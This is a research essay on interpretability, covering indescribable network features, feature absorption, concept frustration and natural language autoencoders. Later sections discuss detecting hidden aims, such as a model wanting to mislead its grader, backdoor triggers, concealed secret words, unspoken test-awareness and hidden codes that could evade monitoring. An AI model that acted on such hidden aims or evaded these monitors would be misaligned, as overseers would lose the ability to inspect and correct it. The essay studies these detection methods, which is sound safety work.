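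Davidson's argument is weakest when a researcher claims that just one component of a network represents a new concept, because she isn't facing a wholly foreign language. People can describe other components of the same network, which was trained largely on human writing, and this common ground could make one unfamiliar category stand out. If the component consistently picked out a category that none of her words matched, she would have some reason to call it a new concept. Davidson's reply that it might equally be an old concept with mistakes would become less plausible as the "mistakes" became more regular.

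### Explanatory optimism

No one has yet settled, through mathematics or the philosophy of language, whether real networks contain features that human language can't describe. Many researchers work on the assumption that they don't. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state this assumption as a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which has two forms.

The strong form is the claim that humans can understand *everything* important for the behaviour of an intelligence, provided that the intelligence has "implicit explanatory knowledge within some explanatory complexity class". The weak form is the same claim about *most* of its important behaviour. Implicit explanatory knowledge means, roughly, that the steps inside a network already amount to an explanation of how it reaches its answers. The humans may have as much time as they need, along with good explanations, memory devices and other tools.

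Neither form is precise enough to test yet. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave it to others to define an explanatory complexity class and to say how to measure "most" of a model's behaviour. They state that they offer no arguments that the principle is true, and they invite other researchers to prove or refute it. They do argue that the field of mechanistic interpretability depends on it. In their view, if people can't understand most of a model's concepts, it is unclear how research aimed at understanding could proceed, and those who do it for safety should consider working on something else.

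That gives researchers a reason to hope the principle is true, but it isn't evidence for it. The dependence may also be weaker than Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest. An auditor can sometimes predict the effect of a component she can't describe, as the nameless version of the Dallas experiment showed. Such work could continue even if the principle were false, though it would yield control and prediction more than understanding.

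Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the principle with a result about computers to make it plausible. A universal Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, can carry out any computation that any other such machine can. Perhaps some minds are universal in a similar way and can understand whatever any comparable mind understands. The physicist David Deutsch has defended this kind of view.

The comparison has a weak point, because carrying out a computation is much easier than understanding it. A person with a pencil and enough paper could run a language model by hand. A model with 70 billion weights needs roughly 70 billion multiplications per token, so at one multiplication a second the first token would take about 2,200 years. The person would then have the right answer, but probably no idea why the model gave it. People can certainly carry out any computation this way, given enough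 time and paper, but that doesn't help an auditor, who needs to understand the computation. Nobody has proved that human minds can understand every computation.

The same paper also contains a better reason for optimism, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't present it as support for the principle. A network can handle new cases only if it has found regularities in its training data, and a regularity allows a shorter description of the data. Features that help a network generalise should therefore be much simpler than the random subsets in the counting argument. But people can't always follow a short description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand.

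Pierucci and colleagues expect that some features could not be described in human language. Theorems show that neural networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, and the theorems do not require that humans can understand the result. Training on human writing should produce many human concepts, but it may also produce intermediate quantities that are useful only for the calculation. Some networks process signals that humans cannot sense, such as the combined readings of an electronic nose. When several AI agents learn to cooperate, their success depends on whether they understand one another. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which such agents developed codes that worked almost perfectly but that people found hard to interpret. They also cite experiments in which agents that started with ordinary language drifted away from it when training rewarded only success at the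 task.

These are good reasons to expect unfamiliar features. The results on cooperating agents are the most direct evidence, because unfamiliar codes actually appeared in them. But none of these reasons shows that any feature is impossible to describe in human language. A code can be hard to interpret because it is arbitrary, like a telephone directory, even if humans could grasp every concept in it.

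The two papers disagree less than their tone suggests, because people may be able to learn a concept that nobody has today. Suppose a network uses 100 such concepts, and people could learn them all with a year of effort. Pierucci and colleagues would have found the unfamiliar representations they are looking for, and the strong form of Explanatory Optimism could still be true. They say they don't aim to declare such representations permanently unknowable, and they hope for translation where it is possible. The papers would conflict only if Pierucci and colleagues claimed that people could never understand some important representation, and they don't claim this.

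The choice between the strong and the weak form matters more to the auditor than the choice between the papers. A single important concept that humans could never understand would refute the strong form, but the weak form would hold despite thousands of them, as long as people understood most of the important behaviour. So a network could satisfy the weak form, which is all that Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the field needs, even if humans could never understand the one component that worries the auditor.

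## How to test the claim that no description fits a feature

An auditor who has failed to describe a worrying component needs to know what that failure allows her to report. A meaning claim concerns one description, but a no-description claim concerns all of them:

for every description d, score(d, feature) < τ

where τ is the lowest score that counts as adequate. One description that reaches τ refutes the claim, but a thousand failures don't prove it, because the next attempt may succeed.

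A researcher can report a failed search instead of claiming that no description fits: "Model M wrote 2,000 descriptions of feature 3310, each of at most 50 English words, from 400 activating passages. None reached a balanced accuracy of 0.8 on new passages." This claim states a length limit, a vocabulary, a search procedure and a threshold. The length limit and vocabulary prevent the feature's own weights, or a word coined for it, from counting as a description.

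A failed search for a description is stronger evidence that none exists when the search would probably have found one if it existed. A researcher can estimate that probability by inventing 50 rules like "an odd number of commas so far", marking which passages satisfy each rule, and giving the marked passages to the same describer without the rules. If the describer recovers 45 of the rules, it misses about one in ten. It always fails when there is no rule to find, so a failure multiplies the odds against such a rule by ten. If it recovers only five, a failure multiplies the odds by about 1.1, which is almost no evidence. These estimates apply only to the kinds of rules the researcher thought to invent.

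### When a search can be complete

A tester can rule out every description if the language for writing them is small enough. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, did this for image networks. Their descriptions are logical formulas, such as "(cat or car) and white", built from concepts whose locations in the images are already labelled. They score each formula by dividing the number of pixels that both the formula and the neuron's activity cover by the number that at least one of them covers.

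With the settings of an earlier study, scoring every formula would take about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. La Rosa and Gilpin avoid most of this work by calculating the highest score that any continuation of a partial formula could reach. Suppose a neuron is active at 1,000 pixels and "cat" covers 200 of them. Adding more concepts with "and" can only remove pixels, so the score can never exceed 200/1,000, or 0.2. If the search has already found a formula that scores 0.3, it can skip these continuations.

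Researchers had used beam search, which keeps only a few of the best formulas at each length. La Rosa and Gilpin found that when the concepts overlapped, 10–40% of the resulting explanations were not the best available. An incomplete search can miss better descriptions even in a tiny language. La Rosa and Gilpin's guarantee holds only for one list of concepts, one maximum length and one set of images. Nobody can search all 50-word English texts this way, so for English the auditor has to ask why her search might have failed.

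### Six reasons why a search might fail

| Possible reason | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The describer is too weak | Use a stronger model, more examples or a human expert | The best score rises |
| The autoencoder has split or merged features | Describe related entries as a group, and the parts of one entry separately | The group or the parts are easier to describe |
| The feature responds to several unrelated things | Sort its passages into clusters and describe each one | A list of short descriptions scores well |
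| The activity is noise | Repeat the tests for existence, with a randomised network as a control | The feature does no better than the control |
| The pattern is too complex for a short text | Raise the length limit | The score rises slowly, including on new passages |
| People lack the concept | Teach people the feature by example | They learn to predict it but cannot explain it in existing words |

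Several of these can be true at once. Only the last would make the feature conceptually new to people, and it is the hardest to establish because the other five can produce the same low score.

When no description seems to fit a feature, the easiest explanation to rule out is that the model describing it was too weak. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) had language models of different sizes describe features and scored the results. One measure, clarity, tests whether new texts written from the description activate the feature more strongly than ordinary texts do. It runs from 0 to 1, and rose from 0.39 with a describer of about a billion weights to 0.61 with GPT-4o. Giving the describer 20 worked examples instead of none raised clarity from 0.53 to 0.61. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far behind current models, so a feature that GPT-4o failed to describe may well be describable today.

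Puri and colleagues also use combinations of measures to work out what is wrong. One feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". New texts about belts didn't activate the feature, so the description scored low on clarity. But the natural passages that activated it did contain the word, so the description scored well on measures that use natural text. This pattern suggests an imprecise description of an ordinary feature. If the description captures the main theme but many strongly activating passages are unrelated to it, the feature probably responds to several things.

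### Splitting and absorption

The autoencoder can also make a familiar concept hard to describe. In *feature splitting*, a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into separate features for commas, periods and question marks. The larger dictionary then has no feature for punctuation in general, though the network may use that category.

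In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found separate features for tokens starting with a capital "L" and a lowercase "l". To detect such splits, they train a classifier for the concept on the best single feature, then on the best two, and so on, counting a split whenever an added feature raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. Splits like this are fairly harmless because each part is still easy to describe, but finer distinctions can be harder to put into words. Puri and colleagues found that clarity fell from 0.57 with a dictionary of about 16,000 entries to 0.46 with one of about 65,000.

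*Feature absorption* is more misleading. A general feature doesn't respond to some of the cases it should cover, because a more specific feature responds to them instead. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines it as a parent feature's failure to activate on part of a child concept.

The penalty on activity causes this. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" by a direction w₁ and the word "short" by a direction w₂, both of length one and at right angles. The activation for "short" is then w₁ + w₂. A dictionary with separate entries for w₁ and w₂ needs both at strength 1, which gives a penalty of 2λ. A second dictionary keeps w₁ but replaces w₂ with the combined direction (w₁ + w₂)/√2. It can represent "short" with this entry alone, at strength √2, which gives a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation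 perfectly, so training favors the second, in which the "starts with S" entry does not activate on "short".

Chanin and colleagues produced this effect in an autoencoder trained on four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only if another did, the entry for the more general feature stopped responding whenever the more specific one was present.

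They then found the same thing in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. Entry 6510 looked like a "starts with S" feature, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short". Entry 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activated instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as entry 6510's was, but its activation on "short" was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing entry 1085 sharply reduced the model's preference for "S" as the word's first letter. After they took the "starts with S" part out of its direction, removing the entry no longer had a significant effect.

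An accurate description of entry 6510 would be "starts with S, except for 'short' and certain other words", and the list of exceptions could become very long. Someone who didn't know about absorption might think the entry represents a strange concept, a little like "grue", when it represents an ordinary one but stays inactive on some of the words that fit. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, an inactive entry doesn't show that the information is absent.

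Absorption is probably common. Chanin and colleagues found it in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives average rates of up to about 0.35, rising with the dictionary's width and sparsity. The rate is roughly the share of a probe's correct classifications in which the expected features were inactive and another was active in their place. These rates come from a spelling task, where labels are easy to get, and could be quite different for concepts such as deception.

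An auditor without a label can adapt the test. She takes the passages where her best description predicts activity but the feature is inactive, and looks for other entries that are active there and partly overlap in direction with her feature. If removing the overlap changes the output in the same way as removing her feature does elsewhere, she should describe the entries together. She can also retrain the autoencoder. *C²R* (2026) proposes a training penalty meant to reduce both splitting and absorption. Chanin and colleagues doubt that changing only the autoencoder's size or sparsity will be enough.

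Dictionaries also merge features that often occur together. Chanin and colleagues cite work in which a second autoencoder, trained on the directions of the first, split an "Einstein" feature into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". If the auditor's component splits this way, she may find the parts easy to describe even if the whole made no sense.

### Plotting score against length

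Testing descriptions at only one length limit may not distinguish a feature that needs a long description from one that no description fits. To tell them apart, the auditor can plot the best score found at each of several limits. The scores below are invented and show balanced accuracy on new passages, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Maximum length | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
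| 5 words | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 20 words | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| 50 words | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 100 words | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 200 words | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.51 |

Feature A's curve rises quickly and then levels off. With a threshold of 0.8, a five-word description is enough to refute the claim that no description fits. The remaining errors might come from absorption, vague wording or the reader's mistakes.

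Feature B's curve rises slowly. The search found nothing adequate within 50 words, but a 100-word description reaches the threshold, so the feature can be described. The auditor should read the longer descriptions to find out why they are so long. A list of separate topics suggests that the feature responds to several unrelated things, and a rule followed by many exceptions suggests absorption. If the text is one connected definition that can't be shortened, people may lack a word for a concept they can understand.

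Feature C's curve stays flat, which could be because people lack the concept, because of noise, or because the describer missed the point. The curve would also be flat for a feature that is active on 10,000 memorised passages chosen by coin toss, since a description that quoted ten of them would cover 0.1% of the cases and raise the balanced accuracy from 0.5 to only 0.5005. A flat curve also doesn't show that longer descriptions are needed. The comma feature's curve stays near 0.5 until somebody tries "an odd number of commas so far", and then jumps to nearly 1.

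The auditor could narrow down the explanations for feature C by training a separate classifier to predict the feature's activity from text. If the classifier does well on passages unlike its training passages, the descriptions have missed a regularity. If it fails, noise and memorisation become more likely, although the classifier may also have been too weak. This test doesn't show that people lack the concept, since a classifier could learn one that people know but the describer never considered.

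The final scores must come from passages that were not used to choose the descriptions. Suppose the auditor tests 1,000 useless descriptions on 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages. Each score has a standard error of about 0.035, so if the errors are independent, the best of the 1,000 will typically score about 0.61 by luck. A longer limit on description length gives the auditor more descriptions to try, which alone can make the score curve rise. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) warns of a related problem, in which testers can inflate a logical formula's overlap score by making the formula longer.

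### A programme for finding unfamiliar representations

To find features that no description fits, Pierucci and colleagues propose starting from the model and leaving interpretation until last. A candidate must pass tests for existence, and the available interpretation methods must give only a weak or unstable account of it.

In the programme's exploratory stage, researchers look for recurring structures and for outcomes these might affect. They then fix the procedure and test it on independent data, so that they don't mistake a coincidence for an effect. The outcome needs a precise definition, but it doesn't have to be meaningful to people. One suggested example is the probability that the first and fifteenth words both contain the letter "a".

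In the causal tests, researchers strengthen the candidate or replace it with a reference value. Pierucci and colleagues warn that zero doesn't always mean that a representation is absent, so researchers have to justify the value they choose. The controls include random directions of matched size and checks that the output remains fluent. To weigh the results, the programme uses a Bayes factor:

BF = P(data | specific effect) / P(data | only context and general disruption)

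If the observed changes are 20 times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second, the factor is 20. Researchers have to specify both hypotheses before they evaluate the evidence.

The last stage before interpreting the candidate is to describe its geometry. Researchers might check how many dimensions it occupies, which other representations are close to it, and whether it persists across layers. They might also find an operation that combines two representations into a third and test that it works in new contexts.

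Pierucci and colleagues call this an abstract framework and report no experiments of their own. Researchers have carried out many of the individual steps on features that people can interpret. Pierucci and colleagues cite, for example, a direction that makes a model refuse fewer requests when removed and more when added. They also cite experiments with formal languages in which autoencoder features matched interpretable properties of the input but had little causal effect. But they present no candidate that has gone through all the steps, and all their detailed examples of unfamiliar representations are hypothetical.

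The programme is better at showing that a feature exists than that it is unfamiliar. A large Bayes factor supports a specific causal effect but doesn't show whether anyone could describe the feature. To show that a candidate resists interpretation, researchers need a failed search for a description, which has the same rival explanations as any other failed search. A merged or partly absorbed feature could pass every test in the programme. Its labels could also vary between attempts only because each attempt used different example passages.

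### Concept frustration

If people lack a concept, the concepts they have might conflict with each other. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who believes that the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. Moving closer to one pole normally means moving away from the other. But if the traveller dives into the ocean, both distances shrink, which makes no sense without the concept of depth.

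They look for such conflicts in a *concept bottleneck model*, a classifier that first estimates concepts chosen by people and then predicts the answer from those estimates alone. It estimates each concept from an activation, which gives the concept a direction. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same activations supplies more directions without labels.

Parisini and colleagues compare directions by their effect on the task. They train an unrestricted classifier, and for each activation they take its predicted probability p and the gradient g, the direction in which its score rises fastest. From the examples where p is between 0.2 and 0.8, they compute

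F = average of p(1 − p)ggᵀ  and  similarity(u, v) = uᵀFv / √(uᵀFu · vᵀFv)

The similarity runs from −1 to 1. Parisini and colleagues call two known concepts and an unlabelled direction a *frustrated* triple when the concepts' similarity to each other and the product of their similarities to the direction have different signs. For example, two concepts might have a similarity of −0.6 to each other and −0.5 each to the direction. Their similarity to each other is negative even though the product is positive (0.25), and one might expect them to agree because both oppose the same direction. The frustration of a pair of concepts is the largest such product, ignoring its sign, over all the unlabelled directions that form a frustrated triple with the pair.

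In 50 simulations of each world, average frustration was 0.198 on a round Earth, where depth affects both distances, and 0.126 on a flat Earth, where depth affects neither. This difference was statistically significant, but an ordinary comparison of directions, which ignores the task, did not detect it. For real data, Parisini and colleagues trained each bottleneck model twice, once with a third concept and once without it.

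| Task | Concepts always included | Withheld concept | Mean frustration without it | Mean frustration with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting sarcastic headlines | Positive sentiment, negative sentiment | Intensity of sentiment | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Telling gulls from terns | White upperparts, gull-like shape | Solid wing pattern | 0.068 | 0.006 |

Frustration fell in both tasks when the model received the missing concept, but the evidence is weak. Each comparison used ten overlapping splits of one dataset and barely reached significance (p = 0.0488). Parisini and colleagues also chose concepts they already knew to be correlated in a conflicting way.

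A frustrated triple isn't a logical contradiction. Three arrows in a plane, each 120 degrees from the next, all have negative similarities to one another, and nothing is missing. Frustration can also arise when the hidden concept is unrelated to the known ones, as in the flat world, which scored 0.126. A score of zero doesn't show that the list of concepts is complete, either. If the unrestricted classifier were linear, g would be the same for every example, so every defined similarity would be exactly 1 or −1 and no triple could be frustrated, whatever concept was missing.

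In the experiments with real data, the first model lacked labels for the intensity of sentiment and for a solid wing pattern, but people already had words for both. Another program had measured the intensity, and the bird dataset contained annotations of wing patterns. Parisini and colleagues withheld this information from the first model. Depth, too, was missing only from the imaginary traveller's concepts.

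The method could still help an auditor decide where to look. If her component strongly frustrates two concepts she understands, she could try to describe what would make them vary together in that unexpected way. To argue that people lack the concept, she would also have to show that adding the component reduces the frustration on new data and that no concept people already have does so equally well. The second point is again a claim about every possible description, so she could support it only with a search.

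## Descriptions that models write from activations

A search for a description can fail because the example passages are the wrong evidence. For instance, if the auditor's component tracks what the model is about to write, the passages that activate it may have nothing visible in common. Researchers can instead train a language model to describe the activation itself.

### From an activation to text and back

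In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues describe the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a tool they built at Anthropic. An NLA converts an activation into a short English text about the whole activation, then rebuilds the activation from that text. A sparse autoencoder also converts and rebuilds activations, but it uses a list of feature strengths instead of text.

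An NLA consists of two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the *verbalizer*, receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector. One token in the prompt is a placeholder. The model converts each token into a list of numbers before the first layer, and the researchers replace the placeholder's numbers with the activation h, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes four or five short snippets, usually fewer than 500 tokens in total.

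The second copy, the *reconstructor*, contains only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads the verbalizer's text, and a learned linear map (plus a constant) turns its own activation at the last token into a guess at h. It sees neither h nor the passage that the model was originally reading, so everything it knows about them has to come from the text. If z is the text and R(z) is the guess, training makes this quantity small:

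loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because its output is discrete text, which gradients can't pass through. In the NLAs for open models, the verbalizer writes several texts for the same activation h. Each text z gets the reward −‖h − R(z)‖², where R(z) is the reconstructor's output, and training makes higher-reward texts more likely.

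Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the *fraction of variance explained*:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Guessing h̄ every time gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If the activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.8 from h̄, and the guesses at 0.24 from the true activations, the FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.8 = 0.7.

The loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true. In some early runs, the text degenerated into gibberish while the FVE went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this partly with a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text that broke off at a random point and listed what a language model must be "thinking about" to predict the next word. The verbalizer first learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activations from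 the summaries. The warm start alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

The second safeguard is a penalty on drifting away from the style of the warm start. At each token, it adds up

p(t) · log( p(t) / q(t) )

over all possible next tokens t, where p(t) is the verbalizer's current probability for the token and q(t) is its probability after the warm start. If training raised the probability of some meaningless symbol from 0.001 to 0.5, that symbol alone would contribute 0.5 · log 500, or about 3.1. The verbalizer can therefore adopt a strange code only if the code improves reconstruction enough to pay for it.

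These safeguards also affect how the text sounds. The verbalizer learned to write from another model's guesses about what a model might be thinking, so its texts would read like reports of thoughts even if the activations contained no thoughts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

### What the texts get right

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for three Claude models, each at a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. The NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. The texts also became better at revealing facts the researchers knew the activations should contain, though some gains were small. On one classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%.

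The descriptions contain many invented details. Another model extracted their claims about the passage that the target model had been reading and checked those claims against the passage. A substantial share were false, and this share stayed roughly flat throughout training. The false claims were usually related to the passage. For example, when the passage was about historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, the NLA named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true.

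If the reconstructor relied on true claims, deleting a true claim should worsen the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found this pattern on average. Among the false claims, deleting those related to the passage worsened the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones. Both differences were noisy, so an auditor can't use the test to decide whether a particular claim is true.

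The two copies might also have developed a hidden code in which, for example, the order of the snippets carries information that no reader would notice. Shuffling the snippets, paraphrasing them or translating them into French would destroy such a code. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Compressing the text to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but compression also removes ordinary content. The small drops from the other changes are fairly good evidence that the reconstructor uses what the words mean.

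The texts also have some connection to what the model does next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," which it would normally complete with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's text already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in this text, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference Δ = R(edited) − R(original). They then added it to the model's activation at the line break:

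h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

When α was large enough, the "rabbit" endings disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", Δ may just have made mouse-related words more likely. A second experiment makes this explanation less plausible. When a system prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earn a reward and the user asked for an odd number, the model almost always gave an even one. After the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random direction of the same kind had less effect. However, even without steering, small changes to the prompt could alter how often the model chose an even number.

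### What the unrecovered share measures

An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20–40% of the variance unrecovered. Pierucci and colleagues describe reconstruction quality as a measure of how much information survives translation into language, but language might be able to express some of what the reconstruction misses.

But training changes this share even though the language stays the same. In a day and a half of training, an NLA for the open model Gemma 3 27B went from an FVE of 0.38 to 0.71, so more than half of the variance its descriptions missed at the start could be expressed in words.

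The length of a text also limits how much of an activation it can describe. If the 4,096 numbers in an activation varied independently, all with the same normal distribution, then according to information theory a text carrying B bits would leave at least 2^(−2B/4,096) of the variance unrecovered. At roughly four bits per token, 500 tokens of ordinary English carry about 2,000 bits, so even a perfect verbalizer would miss about 51% of the variance. This loss would come entirely from the text's length, since a longer text could list the numbers. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which helps explain how an NLA can do better.

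In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) suggest three further reasons why useful information may be missing. They trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and tracked what the texts revealed during training.

A text may omit information because the activation doesn't contain it. After the first 100 training steps, the texts became no more informative about whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. That depends on what the model would have answered without the hint, and one activation may contain little about this. The information may also be in the activation but contribute too little to reconstruction. Plausible methods for solving a maths problem became more common in the texts early in training, then less common, even while reconstruction kept improving. Or the verbalizer may not have learned to report the information yet.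 Some of the models had been trained to conceal a secret word, and the texts revealed the word more and more often for most of the training run.

None of these reasons involves the limits of language. But Bazzani and Mossing could test only for information they could name, so their experiments would not have detected anything inexpressible.

A model may be unable to report something about itself that is easy to put into words. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every wording of the question, it did better when it read NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the document. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that an NLA might miss information the model cannot verbalize. Their example is a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that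 makes a model misbehave. A model may be unable to name its trigger even if other tools can detect it, though the trigger could be an ordinary phrase.

The FVE can also overstate how well language describes an activation. The reconstructor is a copy of the network's early and middle layers, so if the text quotes the original passage, the reconstructor can recompute much of the activation from the quotation. Suppose the auditor's component is active on a certain line of a recipe. A text that quotes this line could allow the reconstructor to recover the component's activity perfectly without helping her understand what the component responds to. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find some verbatim quotation, though the texts are too short to reproduce the long passages used in training.

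A high FVE also doesn't guarantee that the description preserves any particular feature. If an activation has length one and the auditor's component contributes a part of length 0.1 perpendicular to the rest, that part accounts for only 1% of the squared length, so an NLA could miss it every time and still have an excellent average FVE.

Training a second autoencoder whose texts carry the same number of bits but can be gibberish would give a fairer estimate of how much requiring readable English lowers the FVE. If it reached an FVE of 0.9 and the English version reached 0.7, the requirement would lower the FVE by 0.2 for this verbalizer, though a better verbalizer might close that gap.

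### Identifying a state and characterizing it

Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, the public announcement of the method, counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, which is also the training objective. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses a stricter standard that requires each claim to be true of the activation and grounded in it, but does not consider what the activation does later in the computation.

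Šekrst and Geld call an explanation faithful if the role it gives to a state is the role the state really plays in producing the output. They argue that reconstruction tests only whether a text contains enough information to pick out the state. A text can do this and still be wrong about what the state does, just as a witness can describe a suspect well enough for a police lineup without knowing what the suspect did.

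The paper's main example is an imagined NLA text with two claims, that a certain state fires on "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that in this state the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim *identifies* the state by giving the reconstructor its rough location in activation space. The second *characterizes* the state by describing what it is for. If the first claim provides everything the reconstructor needs, deleting the second would not change the score.

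If the second half also improves the reconstruction, it gets credit for moving the guess closer to h, which a false statement can also do. The errors in this table are invented. In the example, the state does soften bad news.

| What the text adds after "fires on 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'" | Reconstruction error | What should happen if a researcher removes the state |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | No prediction |
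| "The model is deciding to soften bad news" | 0.28 | It delivers bad news more bluntly |
| "The model is preparing to admit a mistake" | 0.28 | It admits fewer mistakes |
| "The model is estimating the reader's social class" | 0.33 | It adapts its wording less to the reader |

The claim about admitting a mistake is false, but it uses the vocabulary of apology, so the reconstructor could guess the activation from it as accurately as from the true claim. The claim about social class scores worse because its wording suggests a different activation. The score ranks the texts by how close the reconstructor's guess comes to the activation. To find the true claim, a researcher could remove the state while the model tells a patient about a bad test result, and see whether the model becomes blunter. The Dallas experiment was this kind of test.

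Šekrst and Geld argue that the successful edits to NLA texts don't answer the objection. They accept that changing "rabbit" to "mouse" moves the reconstruction, but say this shows only that the new word picks out a different region. The steering experiment connected that region to the rhyme, and it didn't use the reconstruction score.

They interpret the deletion test the same way. False claims related to the topic helped more than unrelated ones, as expected if the score depends on closeness to the topic. If it measured truth, both kinds should have done equally badly. All the deleted claims were about the passage, so the test did not cover claims about what a state does. If training strongly favored true claims, the share of false ones should have fallen.

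Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested part of this argument on one publicly released NLA. The test used the NLA's reconstructor to turn each candidate text into a predicted activation, then picked the text whose prediction was closest to the real one. It picked the NLA's own text in all 320 comparisons with texts for activations from other conversations. It picked that text only 60.2% of the time when the alternative was a fluent version of the same text with one claim changed to something false, where chance would give 50%.

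The second figure comes from only 35 cases and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so it is about one and a half standard errors above chance. Denamganaï also had to treat the NLA's original text as true, although such texts often contain false claims. Still, the contrast with 320 out of 320 is large, and it concerns the easiest kind of claim, which anyone can check against the conversation. A hidden code is an unlikely explanation, because when an uninvolved model rewrote the text without changing its meaning, the score moved only 2.1% of the way to the score of a text for another activation.

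Researchers have begun to change the training objective. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final phase of training that rewards claims another model can verify and penalizes claims it can refute. The checkable claims became substantially more accurate. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, point out that predicting a single activation wastes information. Suppose an activation is just one number. Given one text, the activation is equally likely to be −1 or 1. Given another, it is 0 with probability 3/4, and −2 or 2 with probability 1/8 each. Although the two texts imply different distributions, the best single guess for both is 0, with an average squared error of 1, so both earn the same reward. Lek and colleagues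 instead train the verbalizer with a model of all the activations that are compatible with a text. In three families of open models, the texts remained useful and invented claims increased more slowly.

Both changes should make the texts more accurate, but neither directly rewards a text for correctly describing what a state does. The first checks the text's claims against the passage, and the second rewards the text for narrowing down which activation it belongs to, which is a better form of identification.

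### When no other method can check the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the texts for themes and testing the hypotheses they suggest in other ways. They don't claim that a good reconstruction proves an explanation. They followed this advice in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where they used NLAs alongside steering, attribution graphs (which trace the influence of features on one another) and searches of the training data.

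Šekrst and Geld grant all this, but reply that the other methods are unavailable where auditors need them most. If an NLA suggests that a model has a hidden aim, auditors usually have no independent record of the model's aims to check this against. Researchers have such a record only when they deliberately trained the model to have the aim.

They see a similar gap in the evidence that NLAs can detect a model's unspoken belief that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that NLA texts mention testing less often when the prompts are more realistic. This supports the existence of some state that tracks the difference. But a state that only registered artificial-looking prompts would produce the same result, so the evidence doesn't establish that the state is a belief about being tested.

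I think the reply is too strong if it means that nothing can be tested, because an auditor can run an intervention without knowing a model's true aims.

Suppose an NLA text contains the claim that the model wants to mislead its grader. A researcher can change "mislead" to "inform", steer the model with the difference between the activations reconstructed from the two texts, and see whether the misleading behavior stops. Šekrst and Geld propose a similar check.

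A positive result could mean that the model already had the aim, or only that it responds to the edit as it would to an instruction in the prompt. As they observe about the experiment with even numbers, the difference between the two texts carries the content of the edit, so the second explanation is possible. The auditor could test it by applying the same edit in conversations where the NLA's description includes no wish to mislead. If the behavior changes just as much there, the edit is working as an instruction, and the result is little evidence about any existing aim. If the model acts on the aim only in rare situations that she hasn't found, she will have no behavior to measure, so the rejoinder holds for such aims.

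### Describing a single feature from its direction

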